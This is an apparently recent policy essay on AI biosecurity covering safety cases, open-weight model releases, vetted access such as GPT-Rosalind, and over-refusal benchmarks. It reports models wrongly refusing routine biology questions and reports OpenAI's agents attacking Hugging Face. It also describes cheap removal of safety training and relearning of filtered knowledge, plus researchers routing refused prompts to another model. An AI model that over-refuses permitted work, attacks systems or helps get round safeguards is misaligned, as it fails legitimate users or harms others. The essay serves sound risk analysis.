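As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published a complete safety case for biology with a numerical limit, an estimate of expected harm and binding triggers. Anthropic has come closest with its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards. In it, Anthropic explains why it considers each of seven ways an attacker might get lasting help from a model unlikely or adequately controlled. These include a public jailbreak, a jailbreak bought on the black market, a stolen customer exemption and theft of the model itself.

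The same report lists developments that could weaken the argument, such as jailbreaks selling for more than the bug bounty pays. If Anthropic learns of a change that matters, a named officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. That deadline is a commitment, but the company describes its list of possible responses only as examples. It also promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year. Anthropic keeps its detailed account of how an attack might happen internal.

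Anthropic declined to quantify the risk because it considered confident numerical claims about catastrophic harm infeasible. But it did estimate that a public jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, and that estimate could be used in a calculation like the one above. With that much exposure, the invented example would have between 0.029 and 0.048 added successes a year, three to five times the figure at launch. The number would be lower if the jailbreaks made the answers worse.

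Anthropic's later reports also describe risk in words. In February 2026, it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and distinguished the risk its own models added from the risk if every developer behaved as it did. In August, Anthropic set out its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, much like a safety case. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the part on chemical and biological weapons as less formalised.

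Anthropic is right that nobody knows the true risk, but a verbal rating doesn't remove the uncertainty. When the company changed "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. They would have learned more from a wide numerical range with its assumptions stated.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The announcement followed the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. It focuses on containing and monitoring models, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case for biological misuse.

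### Building the checks before the emergency

SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that governments should set up institutions for judging biological risk before a model forces them to improvise. It treats the June order against Fable 5 as a warning. Officials had fairly clear signs of what a dangerous ability would look like in software, but in biology they may have to decide what counts as dangerous while deciding how to respond.

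SecureBio recommends that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit their models for testing and fix what the testers find would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants standard tests, run the same way each time, so that scores can be compared across models, and it recommends that unverified users not get advanced biological abilities by default. SecureBio tests models for a living and would benefit from more demand for testing, but its complaint that companies often define the scope of their own tests is fair.

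These measures would supply much of the evidence that a safety case needs, and the evidence would come from people who don't profit from the release. SecureBio acknowledges that the measures would not settle who has the authority to declare that a threshold has been crossed, or what should happen next. A developer can specify what happens next in its safety case by naming the triggers and deadlines. It can't settle the question of authority by itself, because a company with sole authority to declare that its own limit has been crossed can also decide that it hasn't.

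## Open-weight models: release decisions that cannot be reversed

Deadlines for repairing a safeguard are useful only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters), it can't monitor, repair or recall the copies. If testers later find a serious problem, the finding may improve the next model, but people can keep using the old one.

In the hypothetical safety case, a quick repair kept a public jailbreak from adding much to the year's risk. Nobody can repair every copy of an open-weight model. Even if the model had refused dangerous requests well at launch, the added harm would stay at 0.2 successful attacks a year, ten times the example's limit, for as long as attackers found the model useful.

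A developer that wants to publish weights therefore needs evidence that the model couldn't give serious help even after someone has altered it, which means testing an altered model's capabilities before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this position on open-weight models in general, and Chan and colleagues recommend such tests for biology.

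### Refusals that cost little to remove

RAND recently tested a few open-weight models for biological risk. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biology, said in a RAND interview that the models, which she did not name, had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She said that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and that many capable actors could do it. She also said that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack.

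*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), further training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records might end up with a less cautious one.

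Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests in the first place. In the BioTIER test of direct requests, SecureBio found that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

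These rates describe unaltered models, so they mainly indicate how much help a casual user would get. Better refusals would be worth having to limit that help, but they would do little against anyone prepared to look for an altered copy, since people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but they may not need the skill when altered copies are available.

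### Testing a deliberately worsened model

OpenAI tried the worst-case approach on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published on 5 August 2025. It had applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent 19 days earlier. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing, because an attacker could do the same. They also trained it to be better at tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.

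OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that an open-weight model deliberately made more dangerous still performed less well than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High capability. This result is much better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate, which is only informative if attackers leave the model unmodified.

The margin was not large, though. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. That closed model was itself not far below the High threshold, since OpenAI had just argued, in explaining its caution over ChatGPT agent, that its earlier models were already close to it.

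The same comparison also supports the release because an attacker who could not get gpt-oss would have had alternatives. Two Chinese open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well on the laboratory test.

A worst-case test also can't include tools that don't exist yet. The developer of a closed model can retest it when better tools appear, and tighten access if necessary. For an open-weight model, the first release decision has to allow for everything people may later connect to it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a separate RAND study, found that AI agents could already carry out the first steps of using specialised biological software, which could lower the expertise needed to use it. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026), in what appears to be a discussion of the same study, singles out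 the open-weight models as surprisingly good at this. The Anthropic models refused most of the tasks.

OpenAI's example has not become normal practice. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four standards for testing open-weight models and checks 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that no one has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, although it argues that they need a different margin of safety.

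### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Filtering the training data leaves less knowledge in the model for an attacker to unlock than refusal training does. An attacker can still train the missing knowledge back in, so the value of filtering depends on how difficult that is.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the main evidence. The researchers removed text on dual-use biology from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When they tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on text about biological threats, the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

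The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example in a pasted paper or through a search tool. This matters a lot in biology, where much of the worrying material is in published papers. An attacker would have to know which papers to supply, but people also use AI to find papers.

The resistance looks less impressive when measured in money. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. Larger models cost more to retrain, but the author knew of no rigorous study of how the resistance changes with model size.

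Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. As a rough estimate, retraining it would cost about $80,000 if each step cost 400 times as much and the number of steps stayed the same. Most lone novices could not pay that, but an organised group could. Larger models may need fewer steps, which would lower the price. Only one person has to pay, because they can then publish the retrained copy for everyone else.

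With tamper-resistant training, the developer instead leaves the knowledge in the training data, or tries to remove it afterwards, and then trains the model so that later attempts to restore harmful behaviour work badly. One way is to simulate such attempts during training and adjust the model until they fail, but a real attacker may use a method that the developer didn't simulate.

A year after *Deep Ignorance*, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed both data filtering and tamper-resistant training as unsolved problems. Guerra called tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal, but said it was unclear whether researchers would ever achieve them. For now, either method can make an open model harder to misuse, but neither is good enough to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without it.

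### How far open models are behind

Estimates of the lag depend on what the testers measure. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has been about four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index of general capability. *Five Things* (June 2026) calls Epoch's definition of catching up generous and notes that 8 points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, so a different way of counting could easily double the four-month estimate.

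The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). SaferAI, which tested biology as well as cyber tasks, placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

*BioStudyBench* (2026) comes closer to everyday biomedical research. Its 25 tasks ask AI agents to reproduce findings from studies published after the models' training. The researchers ran each task with and without access to data and tools, and these are some of the results:

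| Model | Weights | Tasks passed from prior knowledge | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 24.0% | 74.7% |

Across all eight models, the closed ones averaged 89% with data and tools, and the open ones averaged 70%, though the best open model beat the weakest closed one. The tasks were legitimate research, so the scores are only indirect evidence about misuse, but they suggest that "quite comparable" may be a little too strong for biology as a whole.

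Even a lag of eight months is short compared with the time a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes, so open models may well reach a given level of capability before anyone has finished measuring what people can do with models at that level.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had dangerous biological capabilities. If open models lag behind closed ones in biology by as much as they do in general, open models without classifiers reached a similar level between autumn 2025 and early 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which probably crossed Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, came out in the first half of 2026. An open equivalent could arrive around the end of the year, if it hasn't already.

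### What Meta and the Chinese developers disclose

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is one of the fuller public accounts of a decision to release an open-weight model. The Code World Model is mainly a programming model, but Meta tested its biological and chemical knowledge, including practical laboratory knowledge, and its ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. Meta has one threshold for less skilled people making medium-impact weapons and another for highly skilled people making high-impact ones.

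The model performed no better than three similar open models (Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick). Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe under either threshold.

This is the marginal-risk principle in its simplest form, and it's probably right for this model. But comparing each new model only with recent ones can miss a gradual rise in risk. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was stricter because it also compared a version fine-tuned to be more dangerous with a fixed threshold.

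Outsiders have supplied much of the evidence on Chinese models. CAISI, the American government's testing body, has produced five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tougher line on China's AI developers. CNAS describes the models' safeguards as consistently weak. SaferAI's biology results for GLM-5.2 also came from outside the model's developer, Z.ai. By the standards that Paskov and colleagues propose, disclosure is weak across the open-weight field, so it would be unfair to single out China.

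Kimi K3 is the clearest recent case of a developer publishing a model's weights after a bad test result. On 23 July 2026, British and American government testers reported in a preliminary assessment that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had already put the model into service but had not yet published its weights. It published them soon afterwards, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026). A finding about biological risk might have had more effect than this one about cyberattacks. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that governments have no clear mechanism for acting on such a result, even though they recognise holding back weights as one of the strongest safeguards.

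### The case against leaving open models ungated

The argument that the least safeguarded capable model sets the level of safety is strongest for open-weight models. An attacker refused by Claude or ChatGPT may only have to wait a few months for an open model with the same ability and no working refusals. SecureBio concludes that even the best closed safeguards offer "little practical security" if highly capable, permissive open models are freely available.

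*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the safeguards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on for closed models offer almost no defence once open models are dangerous. One response to this argument is to relax the closed models' safeguards, since they would achieve so little. The other is to extend the precautions to open models.

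Developers can't monitor open models that run on other people's computers, which strengthens the case for restricting these models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could find and ban scientists whose work might support biological weapons because they were using its servers. If they had run an open model on their own computers, nobody would have seen the pattern in their use. Open models can also make similar closed models less secure, because attackers can freely study the open ones to find shared flaws.

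Delay is still useful. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, which gives more and more people reason to acquire it. Restricting access to closed models keeps the newest capabilities from most of those people for a while, and defenders can use that time if they have a plan for it.

### The case for openness

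Open models are useful to people turned away by the safeguards on closed models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher put a routine question about processing clinical samples to six models, and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, judged the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick scored the best answers, from the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and Claude Opus 5's at 75%. The DeepSeek answer cost five cents. The test used only one question and one judge, but the refusal was clearly a mistake, and the open models provided an alternative.

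Defenders sometimes need open-weight models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on Claude models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation because they misclassified it as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, conceded that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in models they can inspect.

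Restricting open weights also raises a concern about concentrated power. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found in a 2024 report that open weights bring less wealthy researchers into AI and make the market less dependent on a few large developers. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act if their capabilities grew.

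The strongest evidence that the marginal risk is small comes from the Active Site trial, in which novices got little measurable benefit from closed models with the classifiers off. An altered open model could offer roughly the same help some months later. Guerra, who wants safeguards for open models, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If that's so, restricting today's open models would hinder science to guard against a danger that mostly lies ahead.

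### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides could accept all these facts and still disagree, mainly about how much doubt should be enough to hold back a model. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, and anyone who agrees with that decision needs a reason to be less cautious about an open model of similar ability. One possible reason is that Anthropic could still sell its model with safeguards, while caution may mean that an open-weight developer doesn't publish at all.

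A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall them once they are published. This favours waiting for better evidence whenever a test of the altered model can't rule out serious help with developing a biological weapon. It doesn't favour withholding models that clearly fall short of that level, as many useful models still do.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system along these lines, in which a model's degree of openness depends on its demonstrated safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would go further in encouraging releases. Under its proposal, American developers would commit to publishing capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, and in return could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. Sophie's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out American restrictions,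 most of which would apply only if the government concluded that open models posed an unacceptable biological risk. All three depend on somebody testing the models properly, which is hard to take for granted given the record of the 37 families.

An American rule would also have little effect on the main suppliers, since the leading open models are now Chinese. Export controls can't recall published weights, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they work only at certain chokepoints. RAND (2026) warns that several of the nine measures in its biosecurity strategy, which include safeguards for open models, become ineffective if the United States acts alone. Much therefore depends on the Chinese government. The day after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity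 to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the pace of AI. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that China may now need its own limits.

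## Restricted access for biologists: reducing wrongful refusals

A company that runs its own model can tighten the safeguards whenever testers find a weakness, but most of the people blocked by tighter safeguards have ordinary reasons for asking. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused to explain what causes hay fever, how asthma medicines work or how antibiotic resistance develops, according to AIChief, citing The Verge. It did explain what cancer and DNA are. Anthropic said the biology filters were deliberately conservative, a trade-off that let customers use the model's abilities sooner.

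Users lost little in these cases, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, typically answered the same questions accurately. A wrongful refusal matters more during an outbreak, or when the work needs the newest model. In a May 2026 online discussion, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user reported that Claude answered questions about hantavirus, a rodent-borne virus that can be fatal, but flagged the chat as soon as the user asked about developing a vaccine. If this unverified account is accurate, the filter did a poor job of separating safe requests from dangerous ones.

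### Why the same filter blocks routine work and misses threats

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured both wrongful refusals of routine biology tasks and wrongful compliance with hazardous ones. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biological hazard. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, six of them in two software set-ups, and ran every task three times on each of the 16 combinations of model and set-up.

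The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the concealed threats. Claude Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than it refused concealed threats.

One routine request contains an alarming word because it involves designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might do. In one of the concealed threats, the user asks for help producing a protein without saying what it is or using any alarming words, and only an attached file reveals that it is toxic.

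Most refusals came from the company's filter. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. A filter that reacts mainly to wording will block the antivenom researcher but miss the toxin, because recognising the toxin requires a person or system to analyse the file.

Wintermute and colleagues found that combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. They take this as a sign that wording triggers both kinds of refusal. But the correlation would also be high if some companies were simply stricter about all biology. The harmless tasks also drew more refusals than the dangerous ones, which is better evidence for the wording explanation because general strictness can't account for it.

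The specialists also chose tasks that would expose this weakness. The routine tasks were full of words likely to trigger a filter, and the threats contained few of them. The results show that wording can cause these filters to misjudge a task, but they don't show how often a typical biologist is blocked or a typical attacker succeeds. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that an ideal model would accept every routine task, since some have dual-use features.

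The benchmark comes from two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, that would benefit from fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of the benchmark's authors, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, as saying that his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "is one of frustration".

Biologists' frustration is likely to grow as they give AI agents longer tasks, because one wrongful refusal can make the whole task fail. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of a wrongful refusal, about a third of such tasks will fail for that reason alone.

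An obvious remedy is to let the model examine the biology before anyone decides whether to refuse. Wintermute and colleagues tried this by asking the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the threats, compared with 13% when they were given the task to carry out. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose from 4% to 20%, so much of the apparent gain may have come from making the model more suspicious in general. The company filters blocked so many requests that few cases were left to compare, and the researchers call these estimates preliminary.

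More encouragingly, LatchBio later reported that Grok 4.6 detected malicious intent well through its own behaviour, without wrongly refusing legitimate tasks in LatchBio's other biology tests. If others can reproduce that result, improving the model's own judgement could reduce both missed malicious requests and wrongful refusals.

### Refusals that better filters can fix

Nobody should need a background check to ask a harmless question, such as one about hay fever. Refusing such a question is an error that the developer can correct for everyone.

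Anthropic seems to have been reducing wrongful refusals in autumn 2026. In November, the share of harmless BioTIER prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from about 37% to 57%. SecureBio traced the increase to fewer blocks by the system around the model. The increase did not require vetting users or, apparently, a new model.

Opus 5.5 still left more than four in ten of the harmless prompts unanswered, though some of these were close to the boundary with dangerous ones. Grok 4.7 answered between 97% and 99% of the harmless prompts, but it refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than Opus 5.5 did. Comparing these two models alone can't show how much of Anthropic's over-refusal is necessary. However, Opus 5.5 improved on harmless prompts with hardly any change in its refusals of dangerous ones, which suggests that at least some of the earlier over-refusal was unnecessary.

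Other questions are hard even for a perfect filter, because the right response depends on who is asking. BioTIER's middle tier, for example, covers risky research that SecureBio would open only to verified researchers. Many chatbots refuse to discuss which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, which relays a TIME article. James Diggans, who works on policy and biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, finds such limits frustrating but right.

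A calculation with invented numbers shows why it can make sense to treat verified researchers differently. Suppose a filter stops 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 10% of honest ones. If 100 in every million requests from the public are malicious, the filter stops 90 of them and wrongly blocks about 100,000 honest requests, or about 1,100 for each malicious request it stops. If vetting reduces malicious requests to one in a million among verified researchers, the same filter blocks about 111,000 honest requests for each malicious one it stops.

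A looser filter is therefore easier to justify for a vetted group. But the calculation treats all malicious requests as equally dangerous. A malicious user who passes the vetting is probably a trained scientist with a laboratory, so failing to block that person could be much worse than failing to block an average malicious user from the general public.

### GPT-Rosalind-6: the same model with fewer refusals

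OpenAI's main attempt to loosen safeguards for vetted users is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biology and drug development. When it launched in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the version that came out in June. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further on biology and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it was still supposed to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The main safeguard was vetting. Unlike with its public models, OpenAI did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produced them.

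GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October. According to Infobae, which reported on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training data or fine-tuning. It differs in which requests it refuses and who can use it. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

OpenAI says it also trained Astra so that its refusals can cover a broader range of dual-use risks for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The same model can therefore have different restrictions for the public, flagged users and approved laboratories.

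The new version is more useful than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. For example, its score rose from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks contributed by practising scientists, and from 16.7% to 37.7% on a test of genomic data analysis. These are OpenAI's own results, and much of the gain may come from the newer underlying model. The results also do not measure how much an approved scientist gains over someone using ordinary Astra.

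### What the 85.0% score means

The change in refusals is clearer on a multiple-choice test of biological risk knowledge that OpenAI created with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions cover practical knowledge that is relevant to creating a biological threat and that people outside the field would struggle to find.

| Result on the risk test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
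|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score when refusals do not count as correct | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score when refusals count as correct | Not given | 85.0% |

OpenAI treats a score of 80% as an indicator of High capability, the level at which it requires strong safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores just below 80% when refusals get no credit. But the model may be able to answer questions it refuses, and someone who got past the refusals might obtain those answers. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which is 85.0% for this model.

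This adjustment adds 6.7 points, less than the 9.4% refusal rate. One likely reason is that the scores use the most common answer from 32 attempts, so the model could refuse a question a few times and still be marked correct.

The adjusted score is deliberately generous, because it counts every refused question as correct and the model would presumably have got some of them wrong. But the model would need only about a quarter of those 6.7 points to reach 80%, so the finding that it crosses the indicator doesn't depend much on this assumption.

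Comparing the two models shows why OpenAI needs the adjustment. They have identical weights, yet Astra's unadjusted score was 15 points lower, presumably because it refused more questions. Anyone who looked only at the unadjusted scores might think that GPT-Rosalind-6 contained more knowledge about biological threats.

GPT-Rosalind-6 crossed the High indicators on three of four tests when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI kept the model's High rating. The company cautioned that the tests measure particular abilities and do not fully assess a model's capacity for biological harm.

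The fall from 29.2% to 9.4% doesn't measure how many wrongful refusals OpenAI removed, because the questions concern biological threats and many of Astra's refusals may be right when the user is an anonymous member of the public. GPT-Rosalind-6 is also stricter than the previous version, which refused only 1.8%. Existing customers can keep using that version for established work.

### Who can apply, and what users must do

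An organisation has to show OpenAI that it has a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, proper governance, and control over who gets access. OpenAI also verifies that non-government applicants are real businesses or institutions and screens them for compliance problems. Government bodies have a separate route, for approved work in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

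OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, Research and Discovery, and two special programmes. Approval for one level does not carry over to the other.

| Route | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Organisations that pass the fuller review | GPT-Rosalind-6 for a limited set of customers, and a version of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
| Discovery | Organisations doing everyday scientific work | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with different safeguards and stricter monitoring |
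| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at American universities | Sponsored access, but not through OpenAI's programming interface |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted teams developing defences against outbreaks and attacks | Access at OpenAI's expense |

Customers must restrict the model to authorised users, and may not share access with outsiders or build the model into a product for their own customers. A qualified person must review the model's output before it influences an experiment, a publication or another important decision. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI also required customers to guard against malicious insiders and remove users who no longer needed the model.

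Human review is a sensible protection against the model's mistakes, but it does little if the scientist reviewing the output intends harm.

Anthropic grants access in a broadly similar way, through Mythos and the earlier exemptions from its classifiers. Both companies mainly assess the organisation, so they rely on it to choose and supervise individual users.

Another approach is to use systems built for a specific research purpose, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that some experts favour such systems over agents that plan and carry out tasks independently. A narrow tool gives a malicious user fewer kinds of help, but it isn't automatically safe. Researchers from six universities warn in the same article that developers often release specialised biological models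 without basic safety assessments.

### Scientists with credentials and unclear intentions

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases, found between December and August, in which it had stopped people from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. These people were working scientists, the group that trusted access is meant to serve.

Two cases involved gain-of-function research, which deliberately enhances a virus to study it. In one, a researcher wanted help with a grant proposal to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and more dangerous. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked the request and later discovered that the researchers were using an outside platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected prompts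 to another developer's AI model.

Such research can contribute to vaccines, and Anthropic does not know whether any of these scientists wanted a weapon. Tom's Guide reports in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that the company blocked them because they had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Common Dreams quotes NBC News as reporting that, in every case, Anthropic suspected the scientists had links to a government or military in a banned country, had deliberately concealed their identity and location, or both.

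A vetting process that checked only whether applicants were genuine biologists, by confirming their degrees, publications and laboratories, would have revealed none of this and might well have approved some of these people. Checking the institution and its country would probably have caught more of them, but a state programme could work through a respectable university or company in a permitted country, and an honest organisation can employ someone who intends harm.

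Anthropic nevertheless concluded that developers need more vetting. Its report says that protecting this kind of knowledge will require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", along with enough stored data to detect misuse. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that states of concern run significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

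### What vetting adds

Vetting still makes misuse harder to hide. An anonymous user who loses an account can try to open another, but an approved laboratory has a known address, a person responsible for access and a reputation to lose. OpenAI can ask a customer to explain suspicious activity, and can restrict or withdraw the customer's access.

Reviewers can also compare a user's activity with the approved purpose. Questions about making a virus more transmissible are hard to judge on their own, but they look much more suspicious if they come from a company that applied for access to develop cancer drugs. OpenAI says it looks for such mismatches using automated classifiers, information about the account or organisation, and sometimes specialist reviewers.

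Vetting is probably better at stopping novices than experts, because few people without training could produce a credible research programme and an institution to vouch for it. That is useful because many specialists worry most about novices. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which respondents said AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled attackers and states. Anthropic's five cases, however, concern the people whom vetting is least likely to stop.

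Monitoring usually happens after the model answers, and this delay is riskier when safeguards are looser. A user of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could receive a dangerous answer before anyone reviewed the conversation. OpenAI also monitors Research customers less strictly than Discovery customers, although Research customers have the newer model. The company presumably trusts Research customers more because they passed a fuller review, but the lighter monitoring makes a mistake in that review more serious.

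Monitoring also requires records, and a drug company may not want another firm to keep its unpublished research. OpenAI says that approval for access does not by itself activate zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store the customer's data. If OpenAI grants it separately, it will have less evidence for detecting misuse by that customer. A developer that relies on monitoring instead of refusals should make record-keeping a condition of access, at least for the riskiest work.

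The concealed threats in BioSecBench-Refusal suggest that monitoring could also help prevent accidents that vetting users can't. An approved scientist might work with a hazardous sequence without realising what it is, and a model that inspects the data could warn them.

### Who is left out

OpenAI has widened access since April. GPT-Rosalind became available to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, with charges starting on 5 October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). CFOtech US reports that qualified organisations without an Enterprise account can use a workspace that OpenAI manages. This should help small companies that can't set up secure systems themselves.

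OpenAI approves organisations, so an independent researcher or a student without a participating laboratory has no obvious way to get access. A small laboratory may do legitimate work but lack a compliance officer, formal access rules or time to apply. University affiliation isn't enough either, since approval for one laboratory does not cover others at the same university.

Researchers in poorer countries face a further disadvantage. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access in October, but only laboratories at American universities can apply. A university elsewhere can seek access as an ordinary organisation, but it must pay and pass a review, which may be harder if OpenAI's staff don't know the institution.

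Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine organisation, is using GPT-Rosalind in work on the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Scientists in those countries could benefit from that work without having access to the model themselves. But a local laboratory that needs help interpreting a sample at short notice would be poorly served by having to apply for access through a process in California.

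The biodefence programme could reduce the gap because it covers the cost of access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic, non-profit and small or medium-sized teams can apply, but their projects must serve biological defence, so a scientist working on cassava disease or antibiotic resistance might not qualify.

Anthropic's terms bar use from a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia, so honest researchers there have no approved way to use its models. A scientist who hides their location to get ordinary help will look, at least at first, like the people in Anthropic's five cases.

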